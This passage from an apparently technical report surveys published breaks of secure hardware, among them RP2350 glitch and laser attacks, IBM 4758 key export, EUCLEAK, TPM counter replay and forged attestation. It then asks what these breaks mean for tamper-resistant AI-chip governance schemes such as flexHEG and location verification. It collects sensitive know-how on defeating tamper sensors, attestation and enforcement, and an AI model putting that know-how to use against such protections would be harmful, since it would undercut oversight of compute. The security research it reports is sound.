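That is far fewer than 2¹²⁸ but still too many for most attackers to try. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each secret bit as either 01 or 10, so that every pair looks the same. It also suggests precautions in case someone learns to read the cells individually.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that an attacker can hire the machine and an operator for $400 to $600 an hour, and that reading one chip takes several days. Three eight-hour days would cost $9,600 to $14,400, which is a lot to spend on one hobbyist's gadget but very little if the chip holds a key that protects thousands of devices.

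### What Raspberry Pi changed

Raspberry Pi said the challenge had lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults despite uncertain timing, and how much a laser attack costs. It released a corrected chip, A4, about seven months after announcing the results. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, A4 has a new boot ROM that blocks the Muench, Courdesses and Hextree attacks, and a modified circuit around the antifuse memory that blocks Cullen's. It does not prevent the ion-beam attack. The list of changes does not include the detectors, so attackers may still be able to cause localised faults and look for another vulnerable instruction.

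The company stopped producing the original version and withdrew unsold stock. Chips already in products keep the old boot ROM, as the first Nintendo Switches did. Owners of these chips can block Muench's attack with a security setting and Hextree's by giving up firmware updates over USB, but no setting stops Cullen's or Courdesses's.

The RP2350's software for decrypting firmware has held up longer than other parts of the design. It splits each sensitive value into several random shares, which reveal the value only when combined, and shuffles the order of its operations. This should hide the key from anyone measuring the chip's power use. At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the software. According to the company's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), nobody had won after almost six months, so it turned off the shuffling to make the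 task easier. It later extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of a winner is encouraging, but it is only moderate evidence of security because, as one commenter objected, the prize may be too small to attract the best attackers.

Several of the attacks would leave marks. Courdesses had to damage the package, and mkesenheimer removed the chip from its board. For its own voltage tests, IOActive removed capacitors and cut a connection on the board. Hextree, however, used pulses from a coil placed over the chip, so an inspector might find nothing afterwards.

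### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks and payment companies use hardware security modules, which respond more drastically. A hardware security module is a computer in a protective enclosure that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request. Its manufacturer may wrap the electronics in a mesh of very fine conductors and embed everything in hard resin. A small circuit continuously measures the mesh. If a drill breaks one conductor or connects two, the electrical reading changes and the circuit erases the keys.

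The keys are stored in ordinary memory that needs constant power, because it is quick to erase. A battery therefore has to power both the memory and the sensors while the module is unplugged. Other sensors detect abnormal voltage or temperature. Cold is a concern because chilled memory can keep its contents for a while after losing power, which would give an attacker time to read them.

The US government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, has four levels, which differ in physical protection among other things:

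| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, for example from seals or coatings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secret keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction and erase the keys, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

These protections need maintenance. Operators must replace batteries in time, because a module that loses all power also loses its keys. The designer cannot safely let the module keep its keys when the battery runs flat, since an attacker would then drain the battery before tampering with the module. Operators therefore need to keep backup keys in another secure place, which attackers can also target.

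False alarms matter more when the response is permanent. Even if each module had only one false alarm a century, an operator with 10,000 modules would lose the keys in about two modules a week. Less sensitive sensors would reduce that number but make it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a proposal for enclosures around AI chips, lists infrequent false alarms as a design goal.

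### Attacks that left the sensors undisturbed

IBM's 4758, a security module on a plug-in card, was the first device to reach the highest FIPS 140 level, in 1998. Three years later Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from it without touching the enclosure. They did it with the commands that bank software uses to create, combine and export keys.

An insider with permission to combine parts of keys could make the module create about 16,000 different keys for DES, an older cipher, and encrypt the same known text with each. A DES key has 56 bits. An attacker who compares every guess with all 16,384 results at once needs to find only one of the keys:

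expected guesses ≈ 2⁵⁶ / 2¹⁴ = 2⁴²

A flaw in IBM's rules for handling longer keys then let the attacker use the discovered key to export more valuable ones. Clayton and Bond estimated that the attack required about 20 minutes of access to the module and two days of computation on a circuit board costing about $1,000. The sensors had nothing to detect because every command was legitimate. The certificate covered the hardware and its basic software, but not the banking software that contained the flaw.

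IBM corrected the software in early 2002. No physical break of the enclosure is publicly known. However, an inspector who found the enclosure intact would have no reason to suspect that an attacker had copied keys.

Payment terminals have to be much cheaper than bank modules, and they stand in shops where staff or criminals can handle them. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also at Cambridge, examined two models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed security evaluations and were designed to erase their stored keys if sensors detected someone opening the terminal.

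The sensors protected the terminal's keys but not all of its connection to the customer's card. In the British system at the time, this connection could carry both the card details and the PIN unencrypted. The researchers reached it with a thin wire, through an existing opening in one model and a small drilled hole in the other, without setting off the sensors. A criminal could have used the recorded details, without the protected keys, to make a magnetic-stripe card for machines that did not check the chip. Someone who knew where to look could see the wire and the hole, but the terminal would continue to work normally.

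### A certified chip with a timing leak

Passports, bank cards and login tokens often contain a secure element, a small chip designed to resist skilled attackers with laboratory equipment. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on secure elements made by Infineon. He demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5, a login token.

The token signs with ECDSA, and Roche targeted k, the secret number that attacks with memory interposers had also exposed. Infineon's software divided by k using a version of Euclid's algorithm whose timing depended on the numbers involved. Roche measured that timing through the chip's electromagnetic field and used it to recover the key.

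The measurements take only a few minutes, but the attacker has to open the token's case and use about €11,000 of equipment. Most accounts also require the victim's password. According to Roche, the weakness went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. The chips therefore resisted published attacks of this kind for a long time, although the error was in a basic calculation that every evaluator could have tested.

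Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched new tokens to its own cryptographic software in May 2024, but owners cannot update the firmware on older ones. The owner might notice the attack from a damaged or replaced case, but a website receives only valid signatures.

### Counters that keep a device from forgetting

A limit on attempts works only if the device keeps a record of earlier ones. On many PCs, the encrypted TPM data on the motherboard's flash chip includes the count of wrong PIN guesses. An attacker can copy this data before guessing and put it back afterwards, restoring the earlier count. This is a replay attack, like those against encrypted server memory.

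To prevent this, some flash chips contain protected counters that should only ever increase. Each new version of the TPM's data includes the current count. At start-up the processor asks the flash chip for its count and rejects data with an older one. The flash chip signs its answer with a temporary key:

temporary key = HMAC(shared secret, session value)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with other data in a hash. The answer must also repeat a random tag from the processor, just as an attestation report repeats the verifier's random number.

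Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, tested this protection on flash chips from three manufacturers and in complete PCs. They found that a voltage glitch made chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market, reveal the temporary key. Once tuned, the attack took about one second. Winbond's datasheet calls for the counter to increase in a "power glitch aware manner". The session value should change at every start, but the Intel systems they recorded always used the same one, so a single glitch gave the attacker a key that continued to work.

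AMD's error was simpler. After sending the flash chip a command to increase its count, the processor did not request a signed confirmation of the new value. An interposer between the two could block the command and return an unsigned success message. The attack works with any manufacturer's flash chip.

The researchers also tried writing an old copy back to the flash chip in nine computers. Seven detected it and reset the TPM. Three of those seven were Intel computers without protected counters in their flash chips, and they seem to rely on a counter inside Intel's hardware instead. The two that accepted the old copy were AMD desktops, also without protected counters, so an attacker needs neither a glitch nor an interposer on them.

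With the count restored at every restart, Werling and colleagues could guess PINs much faster. The table compares worst-case times with the ten-minute delay per guess that Microsoft documents:

| Target | Normal limit | With the count restored |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Hello login, 4-digit PIN | 69 days | 40 hours |
| BitLocker disk encryption, 6-digit PIN | 19 years | 20 days |

These times are calculated from measured guessing speeds. In each demonstration the researchers started close to the correct PIN and found it after 236 guesses. Some of their computers imposed a two-hour delay per guess, which makes guessing under the normal limit take 12 times as long and increases the attack's advantage. Unlike the earlier faulTPM attack, this one does not extract the TPM's secrets, so the attacker has to keep guessing on the victim's computer.

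When the researchers published, none of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft agreed to raise its recommended minimum for Windows Hello PINs to six digits, which lengthens the worst case to 168 days. AMD could probably fix its error in firmware by checking the count after each increase, as long as attackers could not reinstall the old firmware. Winbond would need to change its chips.

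The counters also make repairs harder. When a flash chip in one of the test laptops failed, the researchers could not replace it, because the processor would accept only the secret it shared with the original chip. The manufacturer's repair process required a new mainboard.

To attack the laptops, Werling and colleagues had to replace the flash chip on the mainboard with a connector, which an inspector could see. To attack the AMD desktops, they needed only a device for rewriting the flash chip. Restoring that chip's old data also restored the old count of wrong guesses, so an inspector who checked the TPM would find no record of the attacker's attempts.

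## What the breaks have in common and where they differ

Smartcard evaluators rate the effort of a first successful attack separately from the effort of repeating it, because a bank that issues cards needs to know how hard an attack will be once somebody has published instructions. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls the first effort "identification" and the second "exploitation". Evaluators give each one points for time, skill, equipment and other needs, then add up the points. A higher total means a harder attack.

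Time spent repeating an attack (exploitation) scores more points than the same time spent developing it (identification). Work that takes more than a month scores 5 in identification and 8 in exploitation. Work of one to four weeks scores 3 and 6, and anything under an hour scores 0. An attack that takes two months to develop and half an hour to repeat therefore scores 5 + 0 = 5 for time. One that takes three weeks to develop and three weeks to repeat scores 3 + 6 = 9, even though it took less time to develop.

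The table below applies the six questions to the main attacks, with cost split in this way. "Forged evidence" means the attacker can sign false attestation statements for other machines. Prices exclude the target device.

| Attack | Access | First research effort | Each repetition | Gain | Reach | Repair | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusée Gelée, Switch (2018) | USB port | Reading the boot ROM, then a quick audit | Cable and free software at every start | Unsigned code, keys | Each early console separately | New chips only | None |
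| Bliss, Xbox One (2026) | Circuit board | About two years | Cheap parts, up to 30 minutes at every start | Unsigned code, fuse contents | Each original console separately | None | Wires, reworked solder |
| Foreshadow, SGX (2018) | Software | Unknown | Software only | Attestation key | Forged evidence | Microcode and new keys | None |
| Plundervolt, SGX (2019) | Administrator's software | Unknown | Minutes, software only | Keys inside enclaves | Each machine separately | Voltage control disabled and its state reported | None |
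| VoltPillager, SGX (2020) | Circuit board | Unknown | $30 board | Keys inside enclaves | Each machine separately | None | Board while in use, then solder marks |
| Glitch on AMD Epyc (2021) | Circuit board, flash chip | About 18 days of attempts on one chip | About $42, under an hour on average | Root secret | Forged evidence | None for chips already sold | Board while in use, then solder marks |
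| BadFuse, AMD Milan (2026) | Administrator rights, flash chip | Unknown | Published code | Root secret | Forged evidence | None for chips already sold | Burned fuses |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Memory slot | Unknown | About $50 | Attestation secrets | Forged evidence | Partial, on newer Xeons | Interposer while in use |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Memory slot, administrator rights | Unknown | Under $1,000 of reusable equipment | Intel PCK | Forged evidence | New hardware | Interposer while in use |
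| GPUThor, A6000 (2026) | Program on the GPU | Unknown | About four days to find usable bits, then minutes | Control of the computer | Each card separately | Error correction not enough | Retired memory rows |
| Mining limiter bypass (2022) | Owner's software | About 15 months | Free download | Full mining speed | Most restricted cards | Unknown | None |
| Laser fault, RP2350 (2024) | Opened package | At most five months | Laser equipment, work on each chip | Unsigned code | Each chip separately | New chips only | Ground-down package |
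| Key export, IBM 4758 (2001) | Permitted commands | Unknown | 20 minutes of access, two days of computing | Bank keys | Each module separately | Software update | None |
| EUCLEAK, YubiKey 5 (2024) | Opened case | Unknown | €11,000 of reusable equipment, minutes per token | Signing key | Each token separately | New tokens only | Damaged case |

The research column has the most gaps because researchers usually report what their equipment cost and leave out their own time.

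### How far costs fell

In the cases where both times are known, repeating an attack took far less time than finding it. Buhren and Krachenfels made 486,695 attempts in all on their Zen 3 processor, about 18 days of continuous running at their rate of 1,100 an hour. They could then prepare a server for the attack in under four hours, and the attack succeeded in less than an hour on average.

Most of the effort in a first attack goes into learning where and when to disturb the chip, and written instructions pass that knowledge on. ENISA tells evaluators to assume that a different person repeats the attack from such instructions. In a footnote, it calls this the worst case, since criminal groups competing for profit may not share their methods. Some work has to be repeated however good the instructions are. For example, anyone who repeats the laser attack on the RP2350 has to grind down another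 package.

The equipment for memory attacks fell in price from $170,000 for Membuster to under $1,000 for TEE.fail, but part of that saving came from the weaker encryption on servers. Sakurai notes that the older PC enclaves resisted attacks like TEE.fail. The $170,000 was also the price of buying an analyser when others could be rented. The claim that equipment itself became drastically cheaper therefore relies mainly on a comparison between attacks on different encryption.

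Fault injection has not become steadily cheaper either. According to Liu and colleagues, the first laser fault attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer. Another experiment used a million-dollar X-ray beam to hit a single transistor, and precision accounts for much of the difference in price.

The low prices refute a common defence of secure enclaves, that physical attacks are possible only in a controlled laboratory with expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues report that projects relying on enclaves often dismissed physical attacks for this reason.

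### Why keys were worth more than control

An attacker who breaks into a Switch or an Xbox One controls that one console until it restarts, whereas an attacker with a copied attestation key can impersonate machines anywhere. The attacker can also extract the key at home, away from the access controls and round-the-clock surveillance that Buhren and Krachenfels describe in data centres. They add that AMD's technology has no way to limit how long such a key remains usable.

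A key's value also depends on how many devices share it and how quickly someone can cancel it. ENISA compares two smartcards. One holds only its own keys, which the issuer cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. The other holds keys for the whole system, and a thief may profit from extracting them even if it takes a year. If the first attacker finds a master key common to all cards, repeating the attack scores no points, because the instructions can include the key. All AMD Milan processors share a boot ROM secret of this kind.

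A stolen signing key is useful only when somebody relies on its signatures. The miners who bypassed Nvidia's limiter wanted faster mining, so an attestation key would not have helped them.

### Which repairs worked

Makers recovered best from flaws in code they could replace. Shen and Qin list several attacks on AMD's protected virtual machines that fit this pattern. CacheWarp used a faulty processor instruction to return a virtual machine to an earlier state, and EntrySign let attackers load their own microcode. AMD released updates for both and raised the version numbers, so customers could refuse machines without the fix. In *SGX.fail*, van Schaik and colleagues single out SGX among TEEs because it can recover from a compromise through updates and renewed keys. AMD's versioned keys serve the same purpose.

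Flaws in silicon lasted as long as the chip, though updates sometimes contained them for a while. AMD's version numbers worked on Milan until the BadFuse attack, and the start-up checks against BadRAM worked until the Battering RAM attack.

A new generation of chips removes a flaw only if the designer changes the faulty part. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. Intel lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail, because they use the same kind of encryption with a newer memory standard.

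Some flaws remain because companies chose not to fix them. Intel declined to address VoltPillager, and AMD saw no need to act on BadFuse. Nintendo, Raspberry Pi and Yubico fixed the products they were still making, but not most of the devices they had already sold.

### What an inspector could find on the hardware

The chance of finding a physical attack depends on how long the attacker's equipment has to stay in place. Bliss, the Switch modchips and altered firmware on AMD's Secure Processor all need a new glitch every time the device boots, so the equipment stays inside the case. An inspector who opens the case at any time has a good chance of seeing it.

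An attacker who wants only a key needs the equipment once. A press account quoted by Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, presumably excluding preparation. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM's researchers also say that brief access is enough. Their university, KU Leuven, says that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack "without leaving any trace", but its statement mentions no forensic examination of an attacked server.

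A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an interposer is in a server for three hours in a year, and an inspector makes 12 unannounced visits at random times:

chance of finding it ≈ 12 × 3 / 8,760 ≈ 0.4 percent

A board that stays all year is present at every visit.

Fusée Gelée, Foreshadow, Plundervolt, the commands used against IBM's module and the mining limiter bypass require no added parts and leave the hardware unchanged. Any evidence of these attacks would be in files, logs or the device's behaviour. But an attack that needs no soldering can still mark the hardware, as BadFuse and GPUThor do.

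The processor may not detect an attached device. Lee and colleagues explain that a program in an enclave can detect attacks that interrupt it unusually often. A device that only monitors the memory connection causes no such interruptions, and the researchers knew of no reliable way to detect it with the protections on existing chips.

### What the public record leaves out

The table lists only successful, published attacks. Researchers build reputations on successful breaks and have little reason to write about months of work that produced nothing. Most known failures either were reported alongside a success, as when the GPUHammer team could not flip bits in an A100, or became public because a company offered a prize that nobody won.

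Certification laboratories also try to break chips, but they write their technical reports for the developer and the certification body. A pass would be hard to interpret even if the reports were public. ENISA suggests about three person-months for testing a new chip from scratch, whereas Gaasedelen spent about two years on the Xbox One. About 80 evaluations missed the timing leak behind EUCLEAK.

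The public record also lacks secret attacks and the details of many flaws that companies have fixed. Shen and Qin found the flaw behind MilanLaunchy in a 2021 AMD bulletin that gave no technical details. Outsiders did not know whether the flaw was exploitable in practice until Shen and Qin exploited it. They reported their attack in January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. The public record can therefore be months or years behind what some people know.

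Researchers also choose targets they can obtain and understand. After AMD published part of its Secure Processor firmware in 2023, Tom Dohrmann found several errors in it, including missing input checks. A product with many published flaws may simply be easier to study than one with few.

For these reasons, the record cannot show how often secure hardware fails. That would require a fraction:

failure rate = designs broken / designs seriously attacked

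Ten published breaks could come from 12 serious attempts, a rate of 83 percent, or from 200, a rate of 5 percent. Nobody has counted the attempts, and published breaks undercount the total because some breaks are kept secret. The same problem affects any average time to a first break, any ranking of manufacturers, and typical success rates. For example, Liu and colleagues' figure of about 2 percent for electromagnetic pulses comes from a published experiment, and an attack that never succeeded would not have supplied a figure.

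Other conclusions are safer because they need only one case or follow from how a device works. One forged quote shows that a valid signature can come from a machine without the promised protection. A working $50 interposer shows that the equipment need not cost more than $50, and any secret method could only lower that figure. The greater value of attestation keys follows from how remote verifiers use them, and a flaw in one boot ROM doesn't depend on whether others are sound.

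The record is less reliable about the traces an attack leaves. Most researchers attacked their own equipment and had no reason to hide what they did. They often left the wires, missing capacitors and damaged packages they describe only because it was convenient, and an attacker who expected an inspection would have taken more care.

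## What a chip that enforces rules without reporting shows once it is broken

Several researchers have proposed using secure hardware to make AI chips enforce limits on their owners. Some of these designs would send reports to an outside party, while others would only block forbidden work and send no reports.

### Licences, limits and a guarantee processor

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a detailed design by the engineer James Petrie. The chip generates a random number to stop its owner from reusing an old licence, and the issuer signs a new one. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its silicon, then adds to its usage allowance. Each computation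 reduces the allowance, and the chip stops when none is left.

Petrie proposes spreading thousands of copies of this circuit across the chip, each controlling a different piece of essential logic. Ten thousand copies, at about 40,000 transistors each, would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. A scheme from RAND, a US research institute, would instead slow a chip with an expired licence to 1 percent of its normal performance. Both designs need a counter that cannot go backwards, and Werling and colleagues restored earlier counts on some PCs.

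Workload limits restrict what a chip may do rather than how long it may run. One version stops the chip after a fixed number of operations. Another allows fast connections only within a group of chips approved in advance, and a proposal that Ansari cites would keep traffic outside the group below one gigabyte per second. No chip has such a restriction built in yet. The bandwidth limit could also become less effective without anyone breaking it, because newer training methods can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

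*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read the data and instructions that pass through it, and encrypt or sign what leaves. If sensors detect tampering, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. The owner, a government or a group of states could hold the power to change the guarantee processor's rules.

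The same hardware could sign a statement that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, or it could block training above that amount. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that shows when it has been tampered with is enough for statements about past use. For a promise about future use, they want the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker gets around the rule. Otherwise, an owner who didn't mind being caught could openly break the chip's protections and keep using it.

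Ansari classifies off-switches and flexHEG as needing research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones at the frontier of AI development. Firmware changes would be quicker, but they rely on the security of existing chips, which may lack protection against voltage glitches.

### Reporting tools and proposed US laws

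Nvidia already has a reporting tool, Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, which identifies a data centre's chips and their location. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use it so that the US Commerce Department can audit them.

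The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is also about where chips are. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and counts periodic on-site audits as a mechanism, so the department could choose audits over electronic tracking.

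Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main electronic method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply that arrives after 20 milliseconds must come from within 3,000 kilometres. The measurement locates whatever holds the chip's key, so it locates the chip only if the key has never left it.

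In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

The act would help officials find diverted chips but would not switch them off. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors it, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further, according to Infobae. It would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. In 2025, he similarly wanted to prevent chips from starting without the proper export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*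 described that as much harder than finding a chip's location. The text of the 2027 bill will determine whether the chips would also report to anyone.

### Why silence carries no information

Suppose a regulator believes that one chip in 1,000 is broken, in the sense that it no longer enforces its rule. Each observation should change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if broken) / P(observation if working)

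A chip that enforces rules without reporting sends nothing, whether it is working or broken. The probability of silence is 1 in both cases, so silence doesn't change the odds that the chip has been broken, and a regulator learns nothing about tampering even from ten years of it.

By contrast, if a chip is supposed to report every day, a missing report is evidence that it is broken. Suppose a working chip misses 1 percent of its reports because of ordinary faults, while a broken one misses half. A missing report then multiplies the odds that the chip is broken by 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. This raises the regulator's estimate of that probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 21, which is a good reason to inspect the chip.

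Offline licensing falls between these cases, because the issuer sees requests for new licences. If the requests for a chip stop, its owner may have disabled enforcement, but the chip may also have failed or be in storage. An owner who has disabled enforcement can keep renewing the licence, so continued requests are weak evidence that the chip still enforces its rules.

Outsiders may also measure a data centre's power use or network traffic, but those signals do not come from the chip.

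Someone with access to the machine could give the chip a forbidden task and see whether the chip blocks it. Blocking the task would show only that the rule works at that moment. An AI chip with a break that lasts only until a restart, like the Switch's USB exploit, could run forbidden work for months and still pass the test after restarting.

### Sensors on the chip

Sensors can make attacks much harder, as the RP2350's glitch detectors did, but the winners of Raspberry Pi's challenge found ways around them.

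A sensor inside a chip that doesn't report also can't alert the regulator. The RP2350 sets a status bit after it detects a glitch, but someone has to read that bit, and the reading can't be trusted if an attacker already controls the software that reads it. A sensor could leave a more durable record by burning a fuse, but the regulator would still need a trustworthy way to read the fuse.

Even a complete and accurate sensor log would cover only physical disturbances. The mining limiter bypass and the commands that exported keys from IBM's security module caused no disturbance that sensors could detect. The guarantee processor in a flexHEG would be a programmable computer that accepts updates, so it could have similar software flaws. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source, which would let outsiders look for such flaws before an attacker uses them.

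### Chips that disable themselves

Self-disabling suits silent enforcement better because it doesn't depend on a report. If it works, the attacker ends up with a dead chip and the rule holds. The regulator never learns of the attempt, because a chip that disables itself sends no report, just like one that fails from age.

How well this protects the rule depends on what one success is worth. Suppose an enclosure catches 99 of every 100 attacks, and each failure destroys a chip worth $30,000, roughly the price of an H100. The attacker loses about $3 million in chips for each success. Unlocking 1,000 chips this way would cost about $3 billion, which makes the attack pointless. But if one chip contains a secret that defeats the protection on all the others, the $3 million may be worth spending.

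A false alarm would also do more harm than in a security module, because the owner would lose a working chip and not just its keys. Wiping only the secrets would spare the hardware, and Petrie and colleagues treat destruction of the chip as optional. However, a wiped chip might still compute. Losing the signing key would matter to an owner who has to prove something to a regulator, but much less to one who only wants to run forbidden work.

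An AI accelerator is harder to enclose than a bank's security module because it needs fast connections and heavy cooling. Petrie and colleagues expect that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years, and they accept that early versions may have to settle for less.

### Asking the chip for a signed answer

A regulator could also use attestation on demand, in which a chip that otherwise sends no reports sends a signed one when the regulator requests it. This reveals some breaks. A flexHEG that has wiped its key cannot produce the signed report, and altered firmware on an H100 should lead to a different attestation key.

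But a valid answer can be misleading. It may leave out what the attacker is changing, such as the voltage in VoltPillager, or the attacker may have copied the key, as in TEE.fail.

An answer also describes the chip only at the time of the question. The regulator can shorten the gaps between answers by asking more often, but a chip that answers every hour is in effect a reporting chip, and its owner has to accept the regular contact with an outside party that silent enforcement was meant to avoid.

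A regulator who trusts a forged answer is worse off than one who receives no answer. Suppose the regulator puts the chance that a chip has been broken at one in 1,000, and assumes that only one broken chip in 10,000 could give a correct answer. After receiving a correct answer, the regulator lowers the estimated chance of a break to about one in 10 million. But if the attacker has a copy of the key, a broken chip answers as reliably as a working one, so the true chance is still one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the regulator's estimate.

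That confidence affects what the regulator does next. Suppose one chip in 1,000 is broken and the regulator can examine 50. Choosing at random gives a 5 percent chance of finding it. If the regulator exempts every chip that gave a valid answer, a forged answer reduces the chance to zero. Secret Network's computers went further and sent their master secret to any machine with a valid attestation, which they would not have done for a machine that sent none.

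One of Petrie and Aarne's design requirements is that nobody should be able to falsify a flexHEG's claims with a stolen key. Until a design has met that requirement against determined attackers, a regulator would be wise to treat a valid answer only as evidence that less capable attackers haven't tampered with the chip.

### The cost of breaking thousands of chips

The best argument for optimism is scale. O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips to train a system. An attacker who can break one chip in a laboratory gains little if each of the others requires the same work.

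The glitch attack on AMD's server processors took up to about five hours per server, including preparation. At five hours each, glitching 100,000 chips would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people. If the work ruined one chip in 20, the owner would lose 5,000 chips, worth $150 million.

The workers would also be witnesses. If each of the 250 had a 1 percent chance of telling somebody, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure would be:

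1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Ansari thinks it is economically implausible even for states to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne also rely on scale, saying that an enclosure for verification only has to stop anyone from tampering with a large number of devices unnoticed.

Several attacks avoided this work because someone did the difficult part once and others could reuse it. Owners of early Switches needed only a cable and a free program, and miners needed only a download. Similarly, all AMD Milan processors share a boot ROM secret, so an attacker has to extract it only once.

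Copied attestation keys also spared attackers from repeating an attack on every machine. An attacker who stole one key with Foreshadow, for example, could use it to sign attestations for any number of fake machines. A copied key can fake the evidence that a rule was followed, but it does not let any other chip run forbidden work. An owner who wants to unlock 100,000 chips that enforce rules without reporting still has to change each one or find a flaw they all share.

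The argument from scale therefore holds best when the chips share no useful secret and each attack needs physical work. Petrie's licence design meets part of this condition. Its chips contain only a public key, which can check licences but not create them, so taking one apart reveals nothing that would license the rest. The symmetric secrets in the Switch's TSEC and AMD's Milan processors did not offer this protection. Petrie's design still requires the licence issuer to guard a private key that could unlock every chip. An issuer can also remove a restriction by mistake, as Nvidia did when it released a genuine driver that unlocked its mining limiter on one card.

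Separate identities also help with attestation. If a regulator has a list of 100,000 chips and requires each to sign its answer with its own key, an attacker needs 100,000 keys to fake them all. Nvidia's GPUs already have separate keys.

Having to break each chip separately offers little protection when a violation needs only a few chips. At five hours each, one person could break 50 chips in about six weeks. Ansari cites research that found models well below the usual computing thresholds can still be dangerous, and a rule aimed at such models would have to stay effective on small groups of chips.

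### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" means little unless you specify the attacker, and divides attackers into three tiers. The table lists the attacks Ansari expects from each tier alongside similar attacks on other hardware.

| Tier | Attacks Ansari expects | Similar attacks in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies avoiding costs or reporting duties | Altered firmware, flaws in licence checks, disguised workloads | Mining limiter bypass, MilanLaunchy |
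| 2. Well-resourced groups outside government | Voltage glitches, power and electromagnetic side channels | Glitch on AMD Epyc, EUCLEAK |
| 3. States | Circuit editing, probing inside the chip, sabotage of the supply chain | Ion-beam reading of the RP2350 |

For the first two tiers, Ansari wants breaking the rule to cost more than obeying it. Signed firmware and secure boot should in principle stop most companies. The second tier is harder to stop, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for Petrie's small circuits to include glitch detectors and side-channel protection, whereas a flexHEG can concentrate its defences in one enclosure.

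Past attacks suggest that these tiers are closer together than they look. Any company could afford the board that glitched AMD's processors, and could hire an ion-beam machine like the one used on the RP2350, along with skilled operators. A rule designed to withstand only software attacks by companies may therefore face physical ones, especially after researchers publish a method.

For states, Ansari borrows a different standard from nuclear site inspections. The chip does not have to withstand the attack, but the attack should leave evidence that someone can find later. A chip that does not report will not send that evidence, so someone has to inspect the chip for it.

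Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. A state that added a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging could affect an entire production run. Its agents would not have to open any finished chip, so sensors and enclosures would have nothing to detect. Each chip could sign its responses to queries with a genuine key that had never left the chip.

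## Finding tampered chips by seals, enclosures and inspection

A chip that sends no reports can still carry evidence of tampering, but someone has to inspect it in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments gave them access. A count shows whether any chips are missing. To tell whether the owner has altered a chip, inspectors also need to know what the chip, its board and its firmware were like before the owner received them.

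### What an inspector can compare

O'Gara and colleagues want tampering to leave evidence that is easy for an inspector to notice and hard for an attacker to hide. The simplest check is to look at a seal on the server or on a cover over the board. With the case open, the inspector can compare the board with photographs of an untouched one and look for extra wires, missing capacitors or reworked solder. A chip's package may also show signs of grinding, drilling or regluing.

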